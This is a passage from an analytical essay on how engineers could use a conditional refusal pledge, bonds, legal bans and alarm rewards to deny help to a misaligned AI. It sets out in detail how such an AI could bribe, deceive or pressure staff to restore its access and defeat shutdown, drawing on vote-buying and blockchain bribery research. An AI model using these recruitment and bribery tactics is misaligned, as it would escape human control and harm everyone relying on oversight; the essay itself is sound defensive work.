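However, early signatures go out of date, as the Free State Project found. If a tenth of the engineers left their jobs each year, only about 43 of 73 original signers would remain after five years. The organiser would have to approach the new engineers who replaced them and ask the remaining signers to renew, perhaps once a year.

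The organiser could raise K at each renewal as machines took over more of the work. Once the AI needed ten or fewer of the 100 engineers, no K would be high enough, because even if all 100 signed, a tenth of them breaking their word would give the AI the help it needed. The organiser should then tell the signers this and destroy the list, which would be more useful to the AI than to them.

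## How a richer opponent could break or copy the pledge

So far the AI has offered the engineers only a reward worth 20 points for helping it win. An AI with money could also promise helpers something if it loses, and a well-chosen promise of this kind might never cost it anything.

### The P + epsilon attack

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes an attack that Andrew Miller devised against SchellingCoin, a proposed system for settling questions of fact by vote. Everyone who votes with the majority gets a reward, P, and everyone else gets nothing. If people expect each other to vote truthfully, each does best by voting truthfully too.

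Suppose a statement is false and an attacker wants the majority to vote "true". The attacker promises that if "false" wins, everyone who voted "true" will get P + ε, where ε (epsilon) is any small amount. The table gives one voter's payoff.

| | Vote "false" | Vote "true", no promise | Vote "true", with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "false" | P | 0 | P + ε |
| Most others vote "true" | 0 | P | P |

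With the promise, voting "true" is better in both rows. If everyone votes "true" as a result, the attacker wins and owes nothing. Voters don't have to think the attack will work, because the attacker bears the whole risk of failure.

Miller's attacker offers a refund bonus, as Tabarrok's organiser does. The organiser pays signers if too few people sign, and the attacker pays supporters if too few people support the attack. Neither owes the bonus if enough people join.

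Buterin pointed out that bitcoin has the same weakness. Miners, whose computers add blocks to bitcoin's record of payments, at the time earned 25 bitcoin for each block on the version of the record that prevailed. An attacker could promise to pay 25.01 bitcoin to anyone who worked on a false version if that version lost. Buterin noted that bitcoin had survived anyway, perhaps because enough miners were altruistic to make attackers doubt their chances.

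In case A, an engineer who helps an AI that then fails gets 90 points, while one who refuses gets 100. The AI therefore has to promise each helper slightly more than 10 points if it fails. With a promise of 12, a helper gets 102 points if the AI fails and 20 if it wins, while a refuser gets 100 and 0. As in case B, an engineer who isn't pivotal should then help, however confident she is that her colleagues will refuse. The AI would owe the most, 468 points, if 39 people helped, one fewer than it needs.

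### When one person's choice decides the result

Buterin's table omits the case where a single voter's choice decides which side wins. DanielVarga (2015), in *[LINK] The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, set out a version with 99 players, and a reader pointed out that it has a second equilibrium. If 50 players resist the attack and 49 support it, any one of the 50 would make the attacker win by switching, so none of them wants to. DanielVarga agreed that supporting the attack wasn't a dominant strategy in the usual sense.

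Buterin replied in the comments that he hadn't forgotten this case. People who want the system to survive have a reason to resist, but its strength depends on how likely it is that their choice will decide the outcome. He thought confusion and mistakes would make a 50–49 split impossible to maintain in a very large group, so it was safest to treat that likelihood as zero. He said this was also the main basis of his case against assurance contracts, with or without refund bonuses.

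*Contracting with Externalities* (Segal, 1999) provides some support for this view. Suppose each person has a small chance of failing to respond to an offer. Segal proves that individuals stop being pivotal as the group grows, provided that the expected number of non-responses keeps rising.

A hundred engineers are not a very large group, and each has more to lose than a player in DanielVarga's game. A pivotal player who supports the attack there ends up with 9 points instead of 10, while a pivotal engineer who helps the AI ends up with 20 instead of 100. Even so, if an engineer's colleagues decide independently and each has the same chance of refusing, a promise of 12 points makes helping better for her on average, whatever that chance is.

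The AI may have to promise more to someone who has signed a pledge. Suppose 68 engineers have signed, each has a 10 percent chance of breaking her word, and everyone else helps the AI. Each signer then has about a 16 percent chance of being pivotal, and the AI has to promise her about 21 points. With 73 signers, her chance of being pivotal falls to about 3 percent, and the AI has to promise her just under 12 points. The five extra signatures make the pledge much more likely to survive ordinary lapses, but they also reduce the bribe needed to win over each signer.

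The AI can also promise each person extra compensation if their defection turns out to be decisive. Dal Bó (2004), in *Bribing Voters*, imagines a developer who wants three neighbours to sell their shared green space on terms that would hurt them all. The sale needs two votes. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive. Each neighbour now does better by voting yes whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive, and the developer gets the sale approved for three pennies in bribes.

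An AI could copy this by adding a promise of 81 points to each helper if it wins with exactly 40.

| How many of the other 99 refuse | She refuses | She helps, no promise | She helps, promised 12 if the AI fails | She helps, also promised 81 if exactly 40 help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 or more | 100 | 90 | 102 | 102 |
| Exactly 60 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 101 |
| 59 or fewer | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

With both promises, helping is better in every row, so it is a strictly dominant strategy. If all 100 engineers help, the AI owes neither bonus.

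Dal Bó shows that this works for a group of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. Voters can't prevent it by talking to each other unless they can make binding agreements. Unanimity protects them because it makes every yes vote decisive, so the briber has to compensate everyone in full. An employer could create the same protection by requiring five named people to all approve any request to restore the AI's access.

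The briber also has to pay real money if people dislike the act itself, perhaps out of conscience or because others will see what they did. The same is true if the briber can't make payments depend on how everybody votes. In the three neighbours example, a developer limited to simple offers would have to cover the full loss of two of them.

The engineers could try to exploit the AI's promise. If 61 refused and 39 helped, the AI would fail and owe the helpers 468 points. The group would have 10,078 points in total, compared with 10,000 if everyone refused. Buterin considered a similar plan for voters, in which each votes for the truth with a probability of just over one half. He objected that if the bribe makes the false vote slightly better for an individual, always voting that way is better still, so everyone drifts to the attacker's side. He thought somebody might find a cleverer scheme,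 but warned against relying on it.

Naming the 61 refusers in advance would avoid this problem, because each would know that she was pivotal, but the promise of 81 points is designed for someone who is pivotal.

### A pledge run by the AI

An AI could also use its own assurance contract. It could ask engineers to sign a promise to help it that takes effect only once 40 have signed. If fewer signed, the AI would keep the signers' names secret and give each of them 2 points.

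This would take fewer points than the promise of 12. An engineer who signs a failed pledge hasn't yet helped anyone, so her employer has nothing to punish and the AI doesn't have to make up for a 10-point loss. If the pledge fails, she ends up with 102 points. At worst, the AI owes 39 people 2 points each, or 78 points. The pivotal signer would still lose by signing, but the AI could add a bonus for her as before.

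The AI's pledge would also be easier to enforce in case B. Once 40 people have signed and intend to help, another signer gets 20 points by helping and 0 by refusing, so she has no reason to back out. By contrast, a member of a successful refusal pledge gains 5 points by breaking her word.

However, the AI's own pledge would be vulnerable to infiltrators, just as a refusal pledge is. If 10 of its 40 signers never intended to help, the AI would have only 30 helpers when it acted. Anyone it invited to sign could also report the plan.

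### Approaching people one at a time

*Contracts and Externalities* (Genicot and Ray 2003; final version 2006) studies one principal who wants to sign up many agents. An unsigned agent is better off when more of the others are unsigned too. This describes the engineers fairly well, since an engineer gains from refusing only if enough colleagues also refuse.

When the principal can approach each agent only once, the model has a single equilibrium with two phases. The principal first makes simultaneous offers to some of the agents, on good but unequal terms. It then approaches the others one at a time with much worse offers, worth little more than the least an agent could get by staying free.

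A simplified version of the engineers' problem shows why the later offers can be so poor. Suppose the AI already has 39 helpers and asks the other 61 engineers in turn, with everyone watching. If the first 60 refuse, the last one decides the result alone, and she will help only for more than 80 extra points. If the AI can afford that, the sixtieth engineer foresees that it will win even if she refuses, leaving her with 0, so she accepts the ordinary reward of 20. The fifty-ninth foresees this and accepts too, and the same reasoning applies to each engineer back to the first. The AI wins without paying anyone the extra 80 points, as long as all the engineers believe it would have paid.

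When the principal can keep returning to the same agent, the model has many equilibria. In some, the agents hold out for a while, and they can hold out longer when everyone is more patient. But they always give in after a finite time, and even very patient agents end up clearly worse off than if they had all stayed free. Ray's *Principal-Agent Relationships* compares the principal to an invader whom the agents can't resist while keeping their best payoff.

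Chan's *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts* examines a related strategy in which the principal ranks the agents and makes offers that win them over in that order. The first agent gains by accepting no matter what the others do, and each later agent can work out that those before her will accept.

Genicot and Ray assume that the agents never fail to coordinate, yet the agents still lose. This suggests that a pledge needs to do more than reassure people. The agents have no way to bind themselves before the principal arrives. If 61 engineers have made a promise they can't break, the AI can sign up only the other 39, so it can't reach 40, whatever order it makes its offers in. A pledge made after the AI has signed 40 people is too late, unless those people can change their minds.

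The model makes two other assumptions that a pledge does not change. First, it has only one principal, whereas in practice a government or a rich sponsor might bid against the AI. Dal Bó finds that competition between bribers ends free capture, but that free capture can return if a rival has to pay even a little to enter the contest. Second, agents in the model stay under contract once they have signed, whereas an engineer who has helped the AI once may be able to refuse later, which makes the AI's position weaker than the principal's.

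Delay may also help the engineers more than it helps the agents in the model, because nobody is coming to rescue those agents. If the AI's makers need three weeks to shut it down, the engineers only have to hold out for three weeks.

### Offers that everyone can see

An AI could post its offers where all the engineers can read them, or write to each engineer privately. Segal shows why this matters with several business examples. In one, a monopolist pays customers to promise not to buy from a rival. The rival will enter the market only if enough customers remain free to buy from it, so each signature makes entry less likely. A customer who expects everyone else to sign will sign for very little, because the rival won't enter and there is nothing to gain by holding out. Segal's other examples include people selling votes and "yellow dog" contracts, in which workers promise an employer not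 to join a union.

When offers are public, the principal can commit to all of them at once and so reduce what people expect to get by refusing. If an engineer sees that all her colleagues have attractive offers and expects them to accept, she compares the AI's reward with 0 instead of 100.

Private offers make this harder for the AI. Segal assumes that someone who receives an unexpected offer doesn't change her beliefs about what others have been offered. An engineer who thought the AI had approached nobody else would still expect 100 points from refusing, so she would want at least 100 points to help. On this assumption, the principal (here, the AI) never does better with private offers than by committing itself publicly.

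Real engineers might be more suspicious, since someone who receives a strange offer may well guess that her colleagues have received one too. Segal also concentrates on the principal's best equilibrium, though he reports that the general pattern of his results holds when the agents choose the one they prefer. An AI that wanted to be certain of winning would have to do more. *Contracting against Non-contractible Outsider* (Li, 2025) finds that a principal who wants a guaranteed result can't persuade an agent to expect anything from an outsider that the principal hasn't also guaranteed.

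A briber who makes private offers can lie about how many people have accepted. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa, who, one witness's testimony suggests, tried to convince jurors that he had already bought the others. A juror who believed this would see no point in holding out. An AI could similarly tell each engineer that 50 colleagues had agreed to help. An engineer would have good reason to doubt this if an organiser she trusted had just announced 75 verified signatures.

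### Why a large group can be cheap to bribe

It seems natural that bribing many people should cost more than bribing a few. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, argues that the opposite can be true of bitcoin. Someone who controls most of the computing power used for mining can rewrite recent payments and possibly destroy the currency's value. An earlier estimate by the economist Eric Budish assumed that a briber would have to cover everything the miners would lose in such a collapse. Newman replies that the briber has to cover only the part of the loss that each miner's own decision causes:

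payment = income lost during the attack + (chance that this miner is pivotal × future income lost if bitcoin collapses)

Suppose ten miners each have a tenth of the computing power and roughly a 10 percent chance of being pivotal. Each stands to lose a tenth of all future mining income, so the second part of the payment is about 1 percent of that income per miner, or 10 percent for all ten. With 100 miners holding 1 percent of the computing power each, the total falls to about 1 percent, because each miner has less to lose from the collapse and is less likely to cause it.

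In one of Newman's examples, an attacker reverses about a day of payments by recruiting miners who together hold 60 percent of the computing power, each with no more than 5 percent. The attacker's expected payment to them is at most 12,200 bitcoin, or $310 million at the prices of the time. Covering the miners' whole loss, as in Budish's estimate, would take more than a million bitcoin.

A larger group helps the AI less with engineers than with miners. When mining power spreads out, each miner has a smaller share of the same total to lose, but each engineer has her own income and life at stake however many colleagues she has. If the others decide independently, her chance of being pivotal is at most about 8 percent in a group of 100 where the AI needs 40 helpers, and at most about 2.6 percent in a group of 1,000 where it needs 400. A pivotal engineer loses 80 points by helping, so the AI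 would have to pay up to about 260 points in total to cover that risk for 40 helpers, and up to about 820 points for 400. With ten times as many people, it pays less per helper but about three times as much in total.

The AI might also save money by making offers to more people than it needs. Louis-Sidois and Musolff's *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (2024) gives the example of three committee members who all dislike a proposal that needs two votes. Each member's dislike is worth a random amount between 0 and 1, which the others can't see. To be certain of winning by bribing only two members, a briber has to pay them 1 each, or 2 in total. Bribing all three gives the same certainty for about 0.3 each, or 0.89 in total, because each member is then less likely to have the deciding vote. In their model, the cheapest plan is to bribe at least about 1.5 times as many people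 as the vote requires, or everyone if the group is smaller than that. If people's feelings about the proposal vary enough, the briber does best by making offers to the whole group. An AI that needed 40 of the 100 engineers would therefore make offers to at least 59 of them, and perhaps to all 100.

These bribes depend only on what each person does, so they don't require any promise about the AI's defeat. The briber wins even though the committee members settle on the equilibrium worst for the briber.

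Research on Ethereum suggests how the price of a bribe depends on what the briber wants. Ethereum's validators deposit 32 ether (its currency) and earn rewards for voting on which block of transactions comes next. Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues (2025), in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?*, estimate that a briber could get one block thrown out for less than 0.09 ether, or about $334, shared among thousands of validators. The price is low because each validator would lose only a tiny reward by voting the wrong way. The attack works only if a large share of validators are willing to take money.

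Getting validators to leave the network for good costs far more. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues consider a briber who has 23.9 percent of the deposits and wants 33 percent, enough to threaten Ethereum's ability to keep working. The briber would have to pay about 318,000 validators 9.23 ether each to leave. On the dates they used, that was $34,000 to $41,000 per validator, or roughly $11 billion to $13 billion in total. The extra validator income wouldn't cover the cost, so the briber would need some other reason to disrupt Ethereum.

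An AI would probably face a similar difference between small and large requests. It might have to pay an engineer only a little to approve one login, because she gives up almost nothing if nobody finds out. It would have to pay her much more for months of repair work, and she would have many chances to change her mind.

Miners might pledge to resist an attack until a certain number of others had joined it, and then join it themselves. Newman doubts that they could bind themselves to this, and conjectures that an attacker could always adjust its offers, for instance by paying more until the number was reached and nothing afterwards. The refusal pledge would be open to the same tactic if it released its signers once fewer than 61 people were refusing, because the AI would have to pay well only for the first few defections. But Newman also finds that a little cooperation can be powerful. In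 one example, two miners with 15 percent of the computing power each could stop the attack by acting together.

### Whether the engineers should believe the AI

All these schemes depend on people believing that the AI will pay. Buterin suggests that an attacker could stake its reputation, place the money with a trusted third party, or use a contract that pays automatically. Dal Bó notes that a company that lobbies one legislature after another has a reason to honour its promises. A misaligned AI may face only one contest and so lack that reason, but if it had paid gig workers on time for a year, it would have some reputation.

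The AI's promises also fall due at different times, which gives the engineers different reasons to doubt them.

| What the AI offers | When it has to pay | Why it might not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points if it fails | After its defeat | It may have no money left, or humans may have seized it |
| 20 points for helping it win, or 81 for a pivotal helper | After its victory | Nobody can make it pay |
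| An advance | Before anyone helps | It has already paid, but the helper may do nothing in return |

The AI's promise of 12 points is vulnerable because it falls due when the AI's opponents have won. If an engineer thinks there is only a 1 in 10 chance that the money will reach her, the AI has to promise 120 points to have the same effect. Its largest possible bill then rises from 468 points to 4,680. The human sponsor of a refund bonus has a similar problem, because the bonus falls due when the AI has won.

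An attacker must also convince people that it could pay the largest possible bill, even if it expects to pay much less. In Newman's example, the expected bill is $310 million but the maximum is about $60 billion. Newman suggests that an attacker might be able to insure against the difference, but an insurer would surely hesitate to cover an AI that is trying to take over. The AI could put the money in escrow where the engineers can see it, but then the police may be able to see it too.

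Seizing the money might still be difficult. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues describe contracts that hold a briber's funds on Ethereum and release them automatically to anyone who proves that they did what the briber asked, so the people taking bribes don't have to trust the briber. A government might be unable to stop such a payment, but it could take the money from the recipients, and announcing this in advance would make the promise less attractive. The government would have to identify the recipients, however, and Soóki-Tóth and colleagues think such payments could be made private. They also suggest rewarding people who expose a bribery scheme, which would leave the AI unsure whether an engineer who accepted its offer was about to report it.

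An AI that can't make its promises believable can pay in advance, as it does in case B, but then success is no longer free. Paying 12 points each to 40 helpers costs 480 points whether it wins or loses, and the AI must already have the money. It also has to trust the engineers, who could take the advance and do nothing. Paying in small instalments would reduce that risk, at least for work the AI could check.

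Doubts about what the AI would do after winning could also help the engineers. If an engineer in case A thinks there is only a 50% chance that the AI would reward its helpers, the reward is worth 10 points to her instead of 20. She then refuses if she thinks the chance of blocking the AI is at least 1/2, instead of at least 2/3. But an AI that could punish refusers after its victory might not need to reward anyone. Segal finds that a principal who can design any scheme does best by threatening anyone who rejects it with the harshest punishment available.

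## What would enforce the pledge

A pledge with 68 signatures can survive seven broken promises, but an AI with money could quickly bribe that many signatories. Whether the pledge needs enforcement, and how harsh it must be, depends mostly on what people who help the AI expect to happen to them if it loses.

### When signers need no enforcer

In case A, where helpers end up with 90 points if the AI fails and refusers with 100, signers who trust the count of signatures keep their word out of self-interest. Suppose 73 engineers have signed, each has a 10 percent chance of breaking her word, and everyone who hasn't signed helps the AI. A signer then gets about 97 points on average if she refuses and about 86 if she helps.

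She needs regular updates to sustain that belief, because a count taken on signing day becomes less informative each week. A lawyer could meet the signers every Friday and announce how many were still refusing, much like Cashman's credible poll. The lawyer would have to promise in advance to publish every count, good or bad. Otherwise everyone would infer from the first missing announcement that the number had dropped.

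Case A also assumes some enforcement. If the AI fails, helpers lose 10 points only because an employer, a court or their neighbours punish them. Without that punishment, the engineers would be in case B, where signers need an enforcer and helpers get 105 points if the AI fails.

### What a court could do

Signers can turn a pledge into a contract by exchanging promises, even if they never deal with each other directly. In 1894 the yacht *Satanita* sank Lord Dunraven's *Valkyrie* at a regatta on the Clyde. The two owners had dealt only with the club, each promising to obey its rules, which made an owner whose yacht broke them liable for all damage. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), the House of Lords held that by entering on those terms the owners had made a contract with each other. A refusal pledge could state expressly that each signer makes her promise to all the others, and that nobody owes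 anything until the threshold is met.

Judges won't order people to work, because such an order comes too close to forced labour and a court can't supervise whether someone is doing a job properly. But they will sometimes order people not to work. In *Lumley v Wagner* (1852), the singer Johanna Wagner had agreed to perform at Benjamin Lumley's London theatre for three months and nowhere else without his permission. A rival offered her more money. The Lord Chancellor said he couldn't make her sing for Lumley, but he forbade her to sing for the rival.

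A judge can enforce a refusal pledge by injunction because it is a promise not to do something. The pledge would still have to be narrow, because judges dislike orders that leave people unable to earn a living, and California, where many AI companies are based, voids most contracts that stop employees from taking lawful work elsewhere. A short list of forbidden acts, such as restoring the AI's network access, would probably be easier to enforce than a promise never to work for the AI.

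Compensation is less useful than an injunction. If 75 engineers are refusing and one gives in, the block holds and the others lose nothing, so a court would have no loss to make her repay. If only 61 are refusing and one gives in, the other 60 each fall from 100 points to 0. She couldn't pay 6,000 points, and if the AI won, there might be no court to order it. The signers could agree on a fixed sum in advance, but English and American judges refuse to enforce a sum that is far out of proportion to what it protects. The organiser would have to argue that each breach endangers the whole pledge, even when the block survives it.

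The signers may not need a single contract that everyone signs. Watson (2024), in *Contractual Chains*, studies people who can make contracts only with those they are linked to in a network. A contract between two engineers can require a payment that depends on what a third does. Watson proves that if the network connects everyone, some procedure for making such contracts allows the whole group to reach an efficient outcome. In this procedure, people make and revise contracts over several rounds, insure each other against a third party's failure to act as planned, and agree to penalties for cancelling.

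This would suit people who are afraid of a central list, since each engineer would reveal her promise only to a few colleagues. But Watson assumes that everyone can verify what everyone did and that an outside authority enforces every payment. Engineers facing a misaligned AI are most likely to lack those two things. The model can also have bad equilibria, so reaching a good one still depends on people expecting it.

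Before a court can intervene, somebody also has to discover which engineer is about to help the AI, gather evidence and find a judge, perhaps overnight. That is feasible when one engineer announces that she is leaving to work for the AI, but much less so when 40 engineers answer its questions from home.

### What labour law and competition law allow

The employer may want the engineers to refuse, and then they need no protection from it. They do need protection if the employer denies that its AI is misaligned or takes instructions from the AI.

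American law gives most private-sector employees the right to act together over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court protected seven workers who had walked out of a cold machine shop. Under a separate provision, people who stop work in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions are not considered to be on strike, which can protect them even if their union has promised not to strike. The engineers would need objective evidence that their own workplace was dangerous, and a general fear for humanity might not count.

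These rights don't cover supervisors, who may include the senior engineers with the most access. They also don't generally cover employees who stay at work and draw their pay but refuse some of their tasks. An employer could therefore dismiss the engineers more easily for refusing a short list of acts than for walking out.

Competition law matters more for people who work for themselves. In 1983 about 100 lawyers whom the city of Washington paid to defend poor clients agreed to take no new cases until it raised their fees. The city gave in, but in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the boycott was illegal price-fixing. The lawyers were independent businesses, as gig workers often are, rather than employees. In 1982 the court had protected a boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, but its organisers wanted civil rights rather than higher incomes.

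A refusal pledge looks more like the Mississippi boycott, provided that its signers ask for nothing for themselves, so it would be safer not to combine it with a demand for better pay. Companies would face more legal risk than individuals, because their joint refusal to supply an AI could also harm the rival that owns it. They would want a government's written approval before signing.

### A ban on helping

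A law could bind people who never signed, which no pledge can do. On the earlier figures, the pledge needs 68 signatures if all the non-signers help the AI. If a legal ban frightened half of them into refusing, the pledge would need only 28.

No existing law seems to forbid helping a misaligned AI as such. Criminal law usually punishes people who assist a crime as well as those who commit it, as Just Security explains, but an AI can't commit one. According to LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, the law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents aren't persons, so courts can't readily find an AI's actions illegal. Someone who steals a server for an AI still commits theft, but someone who knowingly rents it a warehouse may commit no offence.

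At present, people hired by an AI are probably liable only if they know they are taking part in a crime. Krook proposes narrowing this gap by making them liable even if they don't know, when the risk is common knowledge. That would give gig workers a reason to ask who is paying them, but it might also punish people whom the AI had skilfully deceived.

The closest model for a ban on knowing assistance comes from counter-terrorism. The U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* sets a prison term of up to 20 years for anyone who knowingly gives such support, or attempts or conspires to do so. Supporters can be convicted without taking part in an attack. The Department of Justice's *Providing Material Support To Designated Terrorist Organizations (Fundraising)* traces the designation system to a 1996 Act, which lets the Secretary of State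 designate foreign groups that threaten American security. An American AI is neither foreign nor an organisation, so Congress would have to write a new law. But official designation would solve one of the pledge's hardest problems, because engineers wouldn't have to decide for themselves whether the AI was misaligned.

Recent American proposals come near such a ban without quite reaching it:

| Proposal | What it would forbid or require | Who would face penalties |
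|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Large AI companies must be able to shut down their systems, and must do so if ordered | Companies, up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence | Companies, which could be dissolved, and individuals, up to 20 years in prison |
| Florida attorney general's proposal, September 2026 | Companies are liable if their AI takes part in a crime | Companies that own, control or distribute the AI |

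The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction among the incidents that would allow the government to intervene. An engineer who defied such an instruction and kept an AI running could cause one of these incidents, but her employer would pay the fines. This would give the employer a strong reason to watch her, which may be nearly as effective as penalizing her.

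Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, go further by threatening individuals with prison. The act's definition of superintelligence includes any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A prosecutor might argue that an engineer who connected such an AI to new servers had deployed it, but driving its van or repairing its cooling system probably wouldn't count as deployment. The Florida plan, described in The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026), covers the businesses behind an AI but not the people it recruits.

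A workable ban would probably need a public list of designated AIs, a short list of forbidden acts and proof that the helper knew what she was doing. It would also have to excuse people acting under serious threats, as criminal law commonly does. That exception is humane, but it makes a ban less effective against an AI that threatens people's children than against one that bribes people. Italy found this when it froze the accounts of kidnapped people's families.

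### Bonds

A bond is a deposit that a signer forfeits on breaking the pledge. Suppose each engineer in case B deposits a bond worth B points with a trustee, and there is a probability d that somebody proves it if she helps the AI. Suppose also that the trustee can take the bond only if the AI is blocked, because otherwise nobody is left to hold a hearing. An engineer who isn't pivotal, and who thinks the AI will be blocked with probability p, can then expect:

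refusing: 100p

helping: (105 − dB)p + 20(1 − p)

Refusing is at least as good when (15 + dB)p ≥ 20, which gives:

p ≥ 20 / (15 + dB)

The quantity dB is the amount a helper can expect to forfeit if the AI fails. If dB is 15, an engineer refuses when she thinks the chance of a block is at least 2/3, so the bond has turned case B into case A. If dB is 85, a chance of 1/5 is enough. If dB is below 5, the bond has no effect, because even someone certain of a block would gain by helping.

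The result changes a lot if the trustee can take the bond as soon as someone proves a breach, before anyone knows who will win. A helper then loses dB on average whether the AI wins or not, and the condition becomes p ≥ (20 − dB) / 15.

| Expected forfeit, dB | Lowest p at which she refuses, if the bond is lost only when the AI is blocked | Lowest p at which she refuses, if the bond is lost at once |
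|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 80% | 67% |
| 15 | 67% | 33% |
| 20 | 57% | She always refuses |
| 85 | 20% | She always refuses |
| 185 | 10% | She always refuses |

An immediate forfeit of 20 points does what no delayed forfeit can, because it persuades even an engineer who is certain that the AI will win. But it does so only if the bond would still be worth having after the AI's victory. If money became worthless, the refusers' bonds would be worthless too, and losing one early would make no difference. Let v be the share of the bond's value that survives an AI victory. The general condition is:

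p ≥ (20 − v × dB) / (15 + (1 − v) × dB)

If dB is 20 and half the value survives, she refuses at 40 percent or above. The trustee could protect the value by returning part of the bond each week to everyone still refusing, so that they could spend it while the shops were open. But as the deposits shrank, signers would have less left to lose.

The AI could also offer to repay any bond that a helper lost. An engineer who fully believed this would ignore the bond and help. If she thought there was an even chance of being repaid, the bond would have half the effect, and an expected forfeit of 85 would make her refuse at 35 percent instead of 20. If the trustee takes bonds only after a block, the offer is free for an AI that wins, as in the P + epsilon attack. If the trustee takes them at once, the AI has to repay its helpers even if it wins. With forty helpers who each expected to forfeit 20 points,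 it would owe another 800 points.

A bond can deter people because it is large or because helpers are likely to be caught. If investigators catch half of all helpers, the bond must be 30 points to produce an expected forfeit of 15 points, and 170 points to produce one of 85. At $1,000 a point, those bonds are $30,000 and $170,000 per engineer. A larger bond also gives honest signers more to fear. If the trustee wrongly convicts 1 percent of them, they each lose an average of 1.7 points on a 170-point bond, which nearly cancels a refund bonus of 2 points. Improving detection therefore seems wiser than raising the bond.

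A sponsor could fund the bonds of engineers who can't afford them and pay each engineer the money if they keep the pledge. Bonds of 170 points for 68 signers would total 11,560 points, or about $11.6 million. This might also avoid some legal trouble for the sponsor, because judges are more suspicious of a penalty than of a reward that somebody failed to earn.

### Penalties against bribery in blockchain research

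Several blockchains already rely on bonds. Ethereum, for example, can confiscate the deposit of a validator who demonstrably breaks its rules. *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2024) models a briber who pays validators to sign two conflicting versions of the record. If the validators who take part hold enough of the voting power, typically a third, the attack succeeds and the price of the blockchain's own token falls.

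The result depends on what the briber pays for. If the bribe is due only when the attack succeeds, everyone staying honest is an equilibrium even without penalties, provided nobody is powerful enough to attack alone. Everyone taking the bribe is also an equilibrium, as long as no single participant could stop the attack. Case A has the same structure, since the AI rewards its helpers only if it wins. If the briber pays for the act whatever the outcome, honesty is no longer an equilibrium. Someone who expects the attack to fail can take the money and lose nothing, just as an engineer in case B can keep the advance.

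Deposits can restore honesty in the second situation. Karakostas and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if and only if no bribe exceeds its recipient's deposit by more than a negligible amount. If the briber offers a few participants more than their deposits, but all the bribes together total no more than a third of all deposits, there is still an equilibrium in which those few accept but are too weak to succeed. In January 2024 Ethereum's deposits were worth $64.6 billion, so this second result would apply to bribes totalling up to $21.5 billion.

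There is also a bad equilibrium in which everyone takes the bribe, and deposits may not remove it. If everyone else accepts, the attack succeeds and the token's price falls, so an honest participant saves only a deposit that has lost much of its value. The more destructive the attack, the less the briber has to pay to sustain this equilibrium. If the token becomes worthless, deposits give no protection against it.

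The engineers' bonds have the same weakness when v is zero. A bond can make refusing sensible for someone who expects the others to refuse, but it may not for someone who expects them all to give in. The engineers would still need a trusted count to know which situation they were in. It would also help to hold the bonds in something the AI's victory wouldn't destroy, whereas blockchains usually hold deposits in the token that an attack would ruin.

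### Rewards for raising the alarm

Rewarding people who report the AI may be cheaper than punishing everyone who helps it. In *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains*, Mouallem and Eyal (2026) consider a group whose members should raise an alarm when something goes wrong, and a briber who pays them to stay silent. A single valid alarm is enough, so the briber has to silence every member.

Suppose each of n members can lose a deposit of λ for staying silent when someone else raises the alarm. In a simple scheme, the alarm-raisers share a fixed reward c and the system destroys the deposits of the silent. The briber can then silence everyone by paying each person slightly more than c + λ, and the total grows in proportion to the group. If the alarm-raisers instead share the forfeited deposits, someone who speaks up alone collects from all the others and receives λ(n − 1). To be sure of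 silencing everyone, the briber has to match that sum for each member:

total bribe = λ × n × (n − 1)

With 100 engineers and deposits of $10,000 each, the deposits total $1 million but the bribe comes to $99 million. With ten engineers, the bribe would be only $900,000. Mouallem and Eyal prove that no scheme with fixed deposits and a fixed budget can do much better, because the bribe can't grow faster than the square of the group's size.

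The members have to choose at the same time, without seeing or being able to prove what the others chose. In another version, they take turns, and whoever raises the alarm collects the deposits of those who stayed silent before them. This version is simpler to run but halves the bribe, to $49.5 million in the example.

This could work well alongside a refusal pledge. A refusal pledge needs 61 people to refuse, but one person can raise an alarm, so an AI that approached many engineers would run a large risk of exposure. However, the scheme assumes that everyone can see the event they must report. If the AI wrote privately to 59 engineers, the other 41 would have nothing to report and shouldn't lose their deposits, so investigators would have to find out who had received an offer. An AI that stood to gain control of the world might also be willing to spend $99 million, if it had the money.

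### Why a smart contract can't decide who broke the pledge

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out when certain conditions are met. It could collect the engineers' bonds, count their encrypted signatures and return the bonds on a fixed date, and no individual trustee could steal the money. But it can read only what is on the blockchain. An engineer who replaces a broken server leaves no trace there, so the program can't detect that she helped the AI.

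Ethereum can punish people for signing conflicting records because the two signatures prove the misconduct and anyone can check them. Karakostas and colleagues note that such penalties are useless against misconduct that leaves no such proof, such as ignoring somebody's transactions. Most ways of helping a misaligned AI also leave no such proof. Mouallem and Eyal address this problem by requiring anyone who raises an alarm to submit evidence that a program or an outside committee can check.

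A committee could report breaches to the smart contract, but then the committee would decide whether a breach had occurred, and the AI could try to bribe it instead. Buterin described the P + epsilon attack on this kind of vote. The contract makes payment reliable, but it doesn't make the committee's verdict more reliable.

Employers could do better by making the forbidden acts leave proof. If restoring the AI's access requires digital signatures from three engineers, anyone who sees the authorisation knows which three approved it, and a program could confiscate their bonds automatically. This would catch people who used the official route, but not someone who carried a hard drive out of the building. An AI that stole an engineer's signing key could also make her look guilty, so the program should wait a few days before taking the money to give her time to dispute it.

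### Reputation, expulsion and conscience

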